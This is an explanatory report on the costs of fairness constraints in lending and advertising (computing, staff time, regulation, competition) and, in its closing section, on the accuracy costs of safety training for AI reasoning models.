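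This kind of selection can mislead even if every published figure is correct. Suppose many firms test a fairness rule that costs each of them 2% of revenue, and each test has a standard error of one percentage point. If firms publish only when the loss is not statistically significant, about half will publish. Their reported losses will average 1.2%, and each firm will truthfully say it found no significant change.

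Firms can also publish the benefit of a fairness constraint without its cost. The abstract of Meta's paper reports a significant improvement in its fairness measure but doesn't mention what advertisers paid. Upstart's account of adversarial debiasing also leaves out the cost.

Imana and colleagues could study Facebook from outside because anyone can buy an advert there. Nobody outside LinkedIn could have repeated its test, and Zhang could study the retailer only because its data were available to researchers. A regulator can require a firm to report costs before anyone knows how large they will be. The Meta settlement could have required this, but the reviewer received figures on who saw each advert and none on what it cost to reach them.

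## Computing and staff time

Profit and accuracy figures leave out what a firm spends on building a constrained model. Training may take more computing, and staff have to test the model, document it and get it approved. Studies have measured computing better than staff time, though mostly on small public data sets.

### Why one fair model can take many training runs

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) introduced the reductions method in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. It turns a fairness rule into a series of ordinary training problems, so a developer can use any learning algorithm that accepts weights on its training examples. The method searches for a balance between error and unfairness:

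$$L(Q, \lambda) = \text{error}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k \,\big(\text{violation}_k(Q) - \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $Q$ is a mixture of models, $\text{violation}_k$ is how far the mixture breaks part $k$ of the rule, $\varepsilon$ is the violation the developer will tolerate, and $\lambda_k$ is a penalty. The software chooses models that make $L$ small and penalties that make it large, in these steps:

1. Set equal penalties for approving too many and too few people in each group. These cancel out, so the first model is the ordinary one.
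2. Train a model on the whole data set, with weights that reflect the current penalties.
3. Measure each group's approval rate and raise the penalties for the parts of the rule that the model breaks.
4. Average all the models so far. Stop if no change of model or penalties would shift $L$ by more than a small amount, $\nu$. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The check in step 4 needs a training run of its own, so each round can take two.

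Suppose group B makes up 20% of applicants and the first model approves too few of the group. With a penalty of 0.05, the next run gives group B's repayers a weight of 1.2 and its defaulters 0.8. Group A's repayers get 0.95 and its defaulters 1.05. Refusing a repayer in group B now counts for more than approving a defaulter in it, so the next model approves more of the group.

The method produces a mixture of models, and the lender picks one at random for each applicant. The lender doesn't need to know the applicant's group at that point, which suits US law. But two identical applicants can get different answers, which would be awkward to explain to the one who was refused.

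For equal approval rates, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the method needs at most

$$\frac{16B^2 \ln(2|A|+1)}{\nu^2}$$

rounds, where $|A|$ is the number of groups and $B$ is a limit on the total penalty. With two groups, $B = 10$ and $\nu = 0.01$, that is about 26 million. This is a worst case, and they don't report how many rounds their own experiments took. In practice the number is far smaller. Fairlearn, a free software package that includes the method, stops after 50 rounds unless the developer changes the limit. A software demonstration called *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn* recorded 29 training runs.

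A developer who wants a single model can instead try a grid of penalties and keep the best result. Equalizing approval rates between two groups takes ten training runs if the developer tries ten values per dimension. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions and requires 1,000 runs. Equalizing error rates across four groups requires six dimensions and a million runs. Agarwal and colleagues say both of these larger grids take too much computation to be practical.

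### Measured time and energy

De Martino, Voria and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough measurements in *Examining the Impact of Bias Mitigation Algorithms on the Sustainability of ML-enabled Systems*. They tested six fairness methods with four learning algorithms on four data sets, and repeated each combination 30 times on one computer.

| Data set | Ordinary training (seconds) | Reductions method (seconds) | Multiple of time | Multiple of energy |
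|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US incomes) | 2.0 | 43 | 22 | 19 |
| COMPAS | 0.12 | 4.5 | 38 | 16 |
| Mep (US medical data) | 0.48 | 36 | 75 | 46 |
| German credit | 0.075 | 15 | 200 | 50 |

The multiple of 200 is probably a poor guide to larger models, because setting up each run can take longer than the training itself when ordinary training takes less than a tenth of a second. The grid version took 4 to 13 times as long as ordinary training.

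On the Adult data, the reductions method narrowed the gap in favourable predictions from 22 percentage points to 1.4, while accuracy fell from 86% to 80%. It used 5,300 joules, or about 0.0015 kilowatt-hours. The relative increases in energy use are large, but the electricity costs almost nothing.

Some methods used less energy than the baseline, probably because they train their own simple model while the baseline averages four algorithms. A method can also use little energy but produce a useless model. The meta fair algorithm used a third of the baseline's energy on the Adult data, but its accuracy was 39%.

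*FairBatch* (2020) timed seven methods on the Adult data, where plain logistic regression took 23 seconds. Adversarial debiasing took 1.4 times as long, and two methods that train a sequence of models took 24 and 34 times as long. Reweighting took less than half as long as plain logistic regression, but the methods made different numbers of passes through the data, so this doesn't mean that reweighting saves work.

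*Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (2021) reports that training the fair version took 105 seconds on the German data, compared with 6.5 for the ordinary version, and 1,456 seconds on Adult, compared with 202. That is 16 and 7 times as long. These ratios understate the slowdown because the fair version added far fewer trees. Per tree, it took more than 30 times as long on both data sets, even though it used a graphics processor on Adult.

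Tuning adds more runs, because most fairness methods have settings of their own. If a method takes 30 runs, a developer who tries 20 settings will train 600 models. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) presents its method's lack of such settings as a selling point.

### Whether the extra computing is worth it

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models, mostly on US census data with up to 2.3 million records. The reductions method took about ten times as long as the gradient boosting it was applied to. Yet for any given gap in error rates, setting a separate cut-off for each group on the most accurate model, with no retraining, did at least as well as every other method they tried.

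This seems to contradict Kozodoi and colleagues, who found that adjusting decisions to equalise error rates was the most expensive of their eight methods. Cruz and Hardt think many earlier comparisons were unfair to this approach. Researchers often required it to equalise error rates exactly, while other methods only had to come close. They also often compared methods that started from different baseline models.

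If Cruz and Hardt are right, the main thing a US lender gets for the extra computing is a way to avoid group-specific cut-offs.

Extra computing may also make the constrained model look better than it should in a comparison. Some of the fairness methods were more accurate than ordinary gradient boosting, and Cruz and Hardt suggest this could be because those methods used more computing. A fair comparison would give ordinary gradient boosting the same computing budget.

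### Computing an explanation

A post-hoc explanation leaves training alone but adds work each time the firm explains a decision. SHAP, the method that Bell and colleagues tested on people, divides a prediction among the model's inputs using Shapley values, a formula from game theory. If $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known, and there are $M$ inputs, the contribution of input $i$ is

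$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Suppose a model predicts default using only income and debts. The average predicted chance of default is 10%. For one applicant, it is 14% given only their income, 20% given only their debts and 30% given both. Learning their income adds 4 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so income contributes 7 points on average, and debts contribute the other 13 points of the 20-point increase.

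Two inputs can form four sets, and each further input doubles the number. The 23 inputs in the FICO challenge can form about 8.4 million sets. The 518 variables in the credit card study by Blattner and colleagues can form about $10^{156}$, so nobody could calculate the values this way.

A decision tree tests only a few inputs before it reaches a prediction, and an input that isn't tested on a path can't affect the result there. The software can therefore go through each tree once and count how many sets of inputs would lead to each end point. With $M$ inputs, $T$ trees, $L$ end points per tree and a depth of $D$ tests, this reduces the work from roughly $TL2^M$ steps to $TLD^2$.

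For a model with 23 inputs and 500 trees, each with 32 end points and a depth of five, explaining a prediction takes 400,000 steps with the shortcut for trees, compared with about 134 billion without it. Making the prediction takes about 2,500 steps, so explaining it is 160 times as much work, but a computer can do either in a fraction of a second. Neural networks have no equally general shortcut. Developers usually estimate the explanation's values from a random sample of sets of inputs, and a more precise estimate requires running the model more times.

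These are counts of steps, not bills. There is no good public measurement of what a working lender spends on computing explanations.

### From a loan model to a language model

The same multiple can add a trivial amount to the cost of training a small model but a prohibitive amount if the model is already expensive to train. The first row below uses De Martino and colleagues' figures for ordinary training on the Adult data, with electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The other two rows use assumed costs.

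| Model | One training run | A hundred extra runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small loan model | 280 joules | 0.1 cents |
| Large loan model | 3 dollars | 300 dollars |
| Large language model | 100 million dollars | 10 billion dollars |

With the reductions method, the developer couldn't save time by doing the extra runs in parallel, because the weights for each run depend on the results of the previous one.

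In practice, a developer would make a large language model fairer by adjusting the finished model rather than training it from scratch a hundred times. *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing* (2022) distinguishes methods that need further training from those that apply a mathematical correction to the model's internal representations. If the original run cost 100 million dollars and one round of further training cost 0.1% of that, a hundred rounds would cost 10 million dollars, or 10%. The added cost therefore depends on the share of the original training that the developer has to repeat.

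### Language models built to be readable

Some constraints on a language model's structure have to be applied during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights, the numbers that connect one part of the network to another, to be zero. After each training step, the software kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

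The part of a model that performs a given task is easier to find when the model has fewer connections. Gao and colleagues tested this on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They removed as much of each model as they could without spoiling its performance on the task. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary one that predicted text equally well. For the quotation mark task, the remaining part of the sparse model had nine connections.

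Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to produce each answer. At the assumed 100 million dollars for an ordinary training run, training a sparse model would cost 10 to 100 billion dollars.

Gao and colleagues think these models could be made more efficient. Many of the artificial neurons stop doing anything during training, and better software could skip more of the multiplications by zero. But they doubt that these models will ever approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, and they consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way. They suggest building readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, or training a sparse model to imitate a leading model on one narrow but important matter, such as deception.

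*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, reports that sparse training still needs substantially more computing than ordinary training, and that models remain difficult to keep readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Readable models also take up staff time. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits (parts of a model that each perform one task) that looked simple. Explaining each one took about a day of a researcher's work. At that rate, one person would need more than four years to explain 1,000 behaviours, and complex behaviours would take longer. Gao and colleagues hope that AI can take over some of this work.

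### Staff time at a lender

For an ordinary loan model, staff time probably costs much more than computing. If an analyst and a lawyer each spend two weeks checking a fairer version of the large loan model above, at 3,000 dollars a week each, their time costs 12,000 dollars, 40 times as much as the hundred extra training runs.

Those figures are invented, because there is no good public measurement of the hours that lenders spend on fairness testing, validation and legal review. Upstart planned to use its new debiasing method only when an approval ratio fell below 0.80. It cited operating costs but didn't say what they were. Computing may have been the smaller part of those costs, since adversarial debiasing took only 1.4 times as long as ordinary training in *FairBatch*.

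### Official estimates for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has prompted the most detailed estimates of staff costs. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include most models that assess people's creditworthiness. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) describes the work involved. The provider has to set up a risk management system, check the quality of its training and test data, and keep monitoring the system once it is in use. Some systems also need an outside assessor.

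An April 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost 17% of total investment in AI, according to the legal news service DataGuidance. The study put staff work at about 29,000 euros a year for one model. Together, these figures imply a model that costs about 170,000 euros to build, so the 17% would not apply to a much larger project.

The main dispute was over quality management systems, the internal procedures a firm uses to make sure its products meet the rules. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned that a small business could pay up to 400,000 euros for one high-risk product. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that led the Commission's study, replied that this was too high. It had estimated 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set up an entirely new system and 71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center's figure is close to the top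 of the set-up range plus one year's maintenance.

CEPS pointed out that only a firm with no such system would pay the full amount, and that later products would cost less. Commission staff left these systems out of their estimate. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the staff said that most companies making AI already had one, so including the cost would be "misleading". Ben Mueller, who wrote the critical study, thought the debate depended on how many AI systems would count as high-risk.

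Both sides may be right about different firms. A bank that already has such procedures might pay little extra, and a company with ten high-risk products could spread the 330,000 euros across them. A start-up with one product and no procedures would pay nearly the full amount Mueller described.

For general-purpose models, the same kind of work takes a much smaller share of the budget. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo on the European Parliament's draft rules, assumed that compliance would take five people three months per model, plus outside evaluations. At $400,000 per person per year, the staff time would cost $500,000, or 0.5% of a $100 million training run.

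All of these figures are forecasts based on drafts of the law, and none measures what a firm has spent on complying with it.

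## How firms respond when their rivals are not bound

Every firm that sells a high-risk system in the European Union bears the costs of complying with the EU AI Act. But a firm may also face a rule that its rivals don't, or adopt one voluntarily, and it can then lose customers to them. Most studies of lending don't count this loss, because they assume that the same people apply whatever the lender does.

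### What 5% of profit means for the interest rate

Suppose a lender earns 4 cents a year on every euro it lends, and a fairness rule cuts that profit by 5%, which is about what Kozodoi and colleagues estimated for reducing the error-rate gap to 0.2. The lender loses 0.2 cents a year per euro and would have to charge about 0.2 percentage points (20 basis points) more interest to recover it.

If the lender leaves its rate alone, it earns 3.8 cents per euro. If it raises the rate by 20 basis points, it still earns 4 cents on each loan it makes, but a share $x$ of its business goes elsewhere. Raising the rate is better if

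$$4(1-x) > 3.8, \quad \text{or} \quad x < 5\%$$

Whatever its margin, a lender gains by passing on the whole cost of a rule only if it loses a smaller share of its business than the share of profit the rule removed.

The number of borrowers who would leave depends on the loan. On a three-year personal loan of $8,700 at 20%, an extra 20 basis points adds about 90 cents a month, which few people would notice. On a $300,000 mortgage, it adds about $600 in the first year, and anyone comparing offers would probably see it. A mortgage lender is therefore more likely to have to absorb the cost.

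The difference in price was much larger in Kenya. In 2016, the government capped bank lending rates at 14.5% a year, when banks were charging about 18%. According to *Interest rate caps, competition, and strategic borrowing*, the country's dominant digital lender, M-Shwari, kept an exemption and went on charging 7.5% a month. Two competitors' digital rates fell from as high as 9% a month to 1.1%. M-Shwari did not match them, which suggests that many of its borrowers couldn't or wouldn't switch. But lenders limited to 1.1% may also have refused riskier applicants, leaving them no cheaper option, so the case is weak evidence that borrowers ignore interest rates.

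Fixed costs put small lenders at a disadvantage even when every lender faces the same rule. CEPS estimated that maintaining a quality management system costs 71,400 euros a year, which is less than one basis point of loans for a lender with 1 billion euros outstanding and about 71 basis points for a lender with 10 million.

### Losing the safest customers

The calculation above assumes that the borrowers who leave are typical. If the safest ones leave first, the lender loses much more.

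In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people each want a one-year loan of the same size. 800 of them have a 2% chance of default and 200 have a 12% chance. A defaulter repays nothing, and the lender pays 3% for the money it lends. It could break even by charging the safe borrowers 5.1% and the risky ones 17.0%. If a rule makes it charge everyone the same rate, it needs to charge 7.3% to break even.

When every lender must follow this rule, the safe borrowers cannot get a lower rate elsewhere. But a rival that is free to set separate rates can offer them 6% and still earn 0.9 cents per euro.

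| Borrowers who stay | Average default rate | Lender's profit per euro at 7.3% | Rate it needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.0% | 0 | 7.3% |
| Half of the safe and all of the risky | 5.3% | −1.4 cents | 8.8% |
| Only the risky | 12.0% | −8.6 cents | 17.0% |

Each safe borrower who leaves raises the rate the lender needs to charge, which gives the remaining safe borrowers more reason to leave. If they all leave, the risky borrowers pay 17.0%, as they would have without the rule.

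This is an extreme case, since few fairness rules require a single rate for everyone. A rule about approvals has the same effect, but weaker. If the lender covers its losses on the extra loans by charging its other customers more, a rival that doesn't make those loans can undercut it.

A lender that uses a simple model can lose its safer customers to a rival with a complex one. The lender's scorecard may put two applicants in the same risk band when the rival's model can separate them. The rival offers the safer applicant a better rate and refuses the other, who then applies to the first lender. Tests on past loans can miss this loss because the lender made those loans before the rival started picking out its best customers.

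A constrained lender can also gain customers. If rivals' models wrongly refuse a group of good borrowers, such as the women with short work histories in the earlier example, a lender that searches for a fairer model may find a lawful way to lend to them at a profit.

Limiting what firms know about their customers may also weaken competition. *Algorithmic Pricing and Regulation* points out that a monopolist uses better information to charge people more, while competing firms may use it to make better offers to customers who are close to switching. A rule that protects borrowers from a monopolist could therefore raise prices where lenders compete.

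### When better prediction becomes less profitable

A lender can also respond by spending less on its model. *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* (Fu, Aseri and colleagues, 2022) analyses a lender that chooses whom to approve and how much to invest in prediction. It concludes that a fairness rule can leave everyone worse off, including the people it is meant to protect. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) uses the term "leveling down" for outcomes in which one or both groups end up worse off.

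The model has two equally sized groups of applicants, regular and protected. An investment of $s$ separates the scores of good applicants from those of bad ones. In group $g$, bad applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and $1-\gamma_g s$, and good applicants' scores between $\gamma_g s$ and 1. With no investment, the two ranges are identical, so the scores are useless. The learning rate, $\gamma_g$, is higher for the regular group, so the same investment separates its applicants better.

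To support this assumption, Fu and colleagues trained models on 3,776 loan applications from the crowdfunding platform Prosper. The best model's predictions were correct for 73% of the men and 65% of the women.

They compare two rules. Under equal treatment, which they take to be current US law, the lender uses the same cut-off for both groups. Under equal opportunity, it sets cut-offs $c_r$ for the regular group and $c_p$ for the protected group so that it approves the same share of good applicants in each:

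$$\frac{1-c_r}{1-\gamma_r s} = \frac{1-c_p}{1-\gamma_p s}$$

As the lender's model improves, the lender can approve more good applicants from the regular group. Equal opportunity then requires it to approve a matching share of the protected group's good applicants. Because the model is less accurate for the protected group, the lender also approves more bad applicants from that group. This reduces the lender's gain from better prediction, so it invests less in it. Fu and colleagues call this a "tax" on learning.

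An example with their formulas shows how large the effect can be. Suppose approving all the good applicants in a group would earn the lender $1 million, and approving all the bad ones would lose it $1.6 million. The learning rates are 1 for the regular group and 0.8 for the protected group, and an investment of $s$ costs $1.55 million times $s/(1-s)$.

| | Equal treatment | Equal opportunity, same investment | Equal opportunity, lender chooses investment |
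|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, $s$ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Good applicants approved, regular group | 56% | 56% | 28% |
| Good applicants approved, protected group | 50% | 56% | 28% |
| Bad applicants approved, protected group | 10% | 16% | 7% |
| Profit (dollars) | 34,400 | 700 | 17,400 |

If investment stayed the same, the rule would help the protected group and cost the lender almost all its profit. By investing less and approving fewer people, the lender recovers half of that profit, but good applicants in both groups lose about half their approvals.

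### When the result fails

Whether equal opportunity harms the protected group depends on how much bad applicants cost the lender. If approving all of them would cost $1.05 million instead of $1.6 million, the rule raises the share of good applicants approved in the protected group from 83% to 92%, even after the lender has adjusted its investment. The regular group's share falls from 99% to 92%. In this example, the rule starts to harm the protected group once approving all the bad applicants would cost about 11% more than approving all the good ones would earn.

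The model also assumes that approving everyone in either group would lose money, which was not true of the seven data sets that Kozodoi and colleagues used.

Prediction is also very expensive in the model. Under equal treatment, the lender in the example spends 96% of its lending profit on it, and the share would be at least 94% for any cost in the range that Fu and colleagues allow. Real lenders probably spend far less, and their accuracy is more likely to be limited by the data they can get. If so, a rule would change their investment very little, and the middle column of the table would be a better guide to what happens to borrowers, though the lender's loss would be a much smaller share of its profit.

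The model has only one kind of investment, which always improves predictions more for the regular group. Hardt and colleagues argued that equal opportunity would encourage firms to predict better, and the model's profit formulas partly support them. In the example, at the same overall investment, a small improvement in predictions for the protected group alone is worth about 16% more to the lender under equal opportunity than without it. A lender that could buy better data on that group would have more reason to do so under the rule.

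Fu and colleagues checked several other objections. Investment still falls if approving more people now helps the lender predict better later, or if the rule encourages applicants in the protected group to improve until they default no more often than the regular group.

They also added competition, but only among identical lenders that all follow the same rule. Investment again falls as the rule becomes stricter. The fall could be larger if a rival doesn't have to follow the rule. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets* describes research in which lenders in concentrated markets have stronger incentives to invest in screening borrowers, because screening has a fixed cost. If a constrained lender loses a fifth of its customers, the fixed cost per remaining customer rises by 25%. It may then cut back on screening and lose more of its good customers to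 rivals that predict better.

### When equal prices drive out a group

*Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* (Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022) studies prices instead of approvals. Its model has a single seller and no defaults, and Cohen and colleagues call competition "unexplored" in their paper, although *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) describes it as a model of a competitive credit market. The model is still useful for working out what a rival would do.

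The seller charges two groups different prices because they value the product differently. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the product costs nothing to make. The most each person would pay is spread evenly from zero to $10 in group A, and from zero to either $20 or $40 in group B. The table compares separate prices with a rule that requires one price for everyone.

| Most that anyone in group B would pay | Prices allowed | Price for A | Price for B | Profit | Consumer surplus |
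|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Separate | $5 | $10 | $7,500 | $3,750 |
| $20 | One | $6.67 | $6.67 | $6,667 | $5,000 |
| $40 | Separate | $5 | $20 | $12,500 | $6,250 |
| $40 | One | $20 | $20 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

When the groups are fairly similar, the rule costs the seller 11% of its profit, and consumers gain more than the seller loses. When the groups are very different, the seller does better by charging everyone $20. Group A can no longer afford the product, group B pays the same as before, and the seller loses a fifth of its profit.

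Cohen and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever demand is linear, as it is here. A small amount of price fairness always increases the combined gains of the seller and customers, but too much can reduce them. Requiring the same share of each group to buy, which resembles equal approval rates, always reduces the combined gains. A limit that narrows the gap between the two prices without closing it could therefore avoid driving out group A.

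An unbound rival would undo the benefit of the rule even when the groups are similar. In the $20 case, group A pays $6.67 instead of $5, so a rival could attract its members by charging $6. The original seller would be left with only group B and would raise the price back to $10, so group B would lose what it had gained from the rule.

Applying this to loans requires some care because a lender's cost depends on the borrower, so a price difference between groups may reflect risk as well as willingness to pay. The seller in the model also knows exactly how demand responds to price. *Dynamic Pricing with Fairness Constraints* (Cohen, Miao and Wang, 2025) drops that assumption and presents methods for a retailer that has to learn about demand while keeping its prices fair. The methods come close to the best possible results, but this retailer has no rivals either.

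*Fairness Regulation of Prices in Competitive Markets* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) includes a second firm. It examines rules against charging loyal customers more than new ones and finds that their effects depend critically on how intense competition is. But the rules bind every firm in the market, as in the competitive version of the model by Fu and colleagues, so neither model covers the case where only one firm is bound.

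### Simpler models and narrower lending

A firm can comply with a rule, as Meta did with its housing adverts, or contest the standard, as Upstart did. It can also decide that paying a fine is cheaper than complying, as in Zhang's calculation for the retailer.

Lenders may also become more cautious than a rule requires. Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* that this happens when lenders can't predict which explanations a court or regulator will accept. Such lenders simplify their models so there is less to explain, avoid certain techniques, and narrow their lending criteria to exclude cases that someone might dispute.

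A lender may need its original training data to explain a decision thoroughly, but those data contain personal information, and it may be unclear whether data protection law allows the lender to reuse them. Bauer and colleagues say this uncertainty encourages lenders to disclose as little as possible.

They expect the result to be less accurate prices, fewer loans for people without conventional credit records, and an advantage for firms that already have large compliance departments. As a remedy, they propose accredited intermediaries with secure access to lenders' models. The intermediaries would give applicants a standard explanation of the decision in their case and supervisors a report on the model as a whole. Sharing the work this way could also reduce the fixed cost for small lenders.

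The argument is plausible, but it comes from a policy letter that offers no data on how many lenders have responded this way. The two defensive responses would also have very different effects. A good scorecard can perform almost as well as a black box, so a lender that simplifies its model moderately may lose little. Narrower lending criteria could do more harm, mostly to applicants who no longer qualify, and a study that counts only defaults and profit on the remaining loans would not measure the harm to them.

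### The end of the federal disparate-impact rule

US lenders, by contrast, recently had a constraint removed. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed dropping disparate impact from its nearly 50-year-old credit regulation. It published the final rule on 22 April 2026 and put it into effect on 21 July. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau had never before taken the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability.

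The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The headline of PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* (2026) shows that lenders supported it. But their support is not good evidence that fairer models are expensive, because a lender that would lose almost nothing by using one might still want to avoid lawsuits and the staff time needed to prepare for them.

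The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special purpose credit programs like the one Upstart proposed. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* (2026) that the rule practically eliminates such programs at for-profit lenders. So the bureau has removed a duty to avoid unequal outcomes and made it harder for lenders to reduce them voluntarily.

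Lenders can't be sure that the duty is gone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the Act, and the lawsuit two organisations filed in October could lead to a ruling. But the immediate pressure on lenders has fallen. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the rule as one of several moves by the Trump administration to curb fair-lending supervision and enforcement.

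The European Union's AI Act places new duties on lenders, but this gives US lenders little competitive advantage because they have to follow the same rules to serve European customers. Bound and unbound lenders are more likely to compete within the United States, where a lender that still gives up some profit for fairness may now have rivals that no longer do so.

### Will lenders stop looking for fairer models?

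By early December 2026, the new rule had been in force for less than five months, which is too short to show how lenders' models will change. Lenders' incentives suggest that their response will depend on how much a fairer model costs them. A lender that has already found a fairer model with the same profit gains nothing by abandoning it, but one whose fairer model costs it 20 basis points now has more reason to drop it, especially in a market where borrowers compare rates.

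The small outside test of Meta's system fits this prediction, since the effect was much weaker on job and credit adverts, for which Meta had no targets to meet.

Lenders may also stop searching, even when a search might find an improvement that costs nothing, because testing takes staff time and creates a record that a court could later use against them. But cautious lenders may keep testing for now, because if courts reject the bureau's reading, a lender that stopped will be less able to defend its model.

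Outside researchers could look for a change in mortgage lending, where lenders record applicants' race and sex. For most other loans, they would need a lender's permission to see its data and would then have to estimate applicants' race and sex.

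## The cost of making general AI models safe

Lenders that give up profit for fairness may lose customers to rivals, and companies that build general AI models face a similar risk when they spend time and computing power on safety. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, use other models to monitor it, or stop work until better safeguards are ready. Each measure has a safety cost, which is the capability, money, computing power or time the developer gives up.

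### The alignment tax

The loss of capability is often called the alignment tax or safety tax. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) credits the researcher Paul Christiano with a broader 2019 definition, the extra cost of deploying a system that follows human values instead of an equivalent one that doesn't.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to measure this cost in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They found that simple ways of making a language model more helpful, honest and harmless did not reduce the performance of large models. However, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that OpenAI's GPT-3 became worse at some reading and translation tests after they retrained it using people's ratings. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the retraining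 removed most of the loss. The retraining took about 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3 originally.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes. The early results don't show that the loss is inevitable, since it depended on the method and perhaps on model size.

### Accuracy lost to safety training

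Most recent measurements concern reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a reasoning model that other researchers had built from an ordinary model and trained it to refuse harmful requests. They used 1,000 examples from either the SafeChain data set, whose examples contain long reasoning, or DirectRefusal, whose examples contain a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal.

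| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful questions that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Reasoning model trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

As in lending, the measured loss depends on the baseline. DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points compared with the reasoning model, but by only 8 compared with the ordinary model. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points compared with the reasoning model, but its model was 16 points more accurate than the ordinary one and less safe.

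Accuracy also falls more steeply as the model gets close to perfect safety, just as lenders' costs rose steeply when they had to approve riskier and riskier applicants. Halving the share of harmful answers lowered accuracy by 7 points, and removing nearly all the rest lowered it by another 24. But the two data sets differ in style as well as strictness, so some of the extra loss may come from training the model to reason briefly.

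Safety training can also reduce a model's accuracy without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues trained a different reasoning model on SafeChain, its accuracy on a science test fell by 8 points and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Each training run took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the main problem was the source of the training examples. Researchers usually take these from another model, and training on them may push a model away from its own way of reasoning. Xie and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite the examples in its own words before they trained it on them.

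They tested this on a smaller reasoning model with an average accuracy of 57.8%. Training on the original examples lowered accuracy to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the data set. Training on the rewritten examples recovered much of that loss but not all of it, with accuracy between 42.3% and 48.7%. The model still averaged at least 96% safe answers across three safety tests. On a fourth, it gave harmful answers to between 2% and 40% of requests, depending on the data set, which was about the same as with the original examples or lower.

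The exact figures may depend on a limit of 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, which may have cut off some of the reasoning model's longer answers. Even before safety training, that model scored 28.7% on one broad knowledge test, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 57.4%.

### A method that almost removes the loss

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax as

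$$\text{safety tax} = \max(0,\ \text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after})$$

The formula counts any gain in accuracy as a tax of zero. If safety training had no effect and test scores went up or down by chance, the average tax over many models would still be above zero.

Their method trains for safety and reasoning together. Each training step changes the model's weights slightly. Write $g_s$ for the change that would most improve safety and $g_r$ for the one that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, the method replaces $g_s$ with

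$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, $g_s$ is (3, −1) and $g_r$ is (0, 2). Their inner product is −2, so they conflict, and the corrected safety change is (3, 0). The model still learns from the safety example through the first weight, but leaves the second alone because the original change to it would have hurt reasoning. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the calculation assumes that each step is very small.

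The table shows average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. The sizes are in billions of weights.

| Size of model | Before safety training | After five other methods | After SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45.9% | 43.5% to 46.0% | 47.4% |
| 7 | 65.5% | 60.0% to 63.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 | 73.4% | 64.4% to 72.6% | 73.8% |

Sun and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Its score on a knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, while its score for reasoning safely rose from 38% to 73%.

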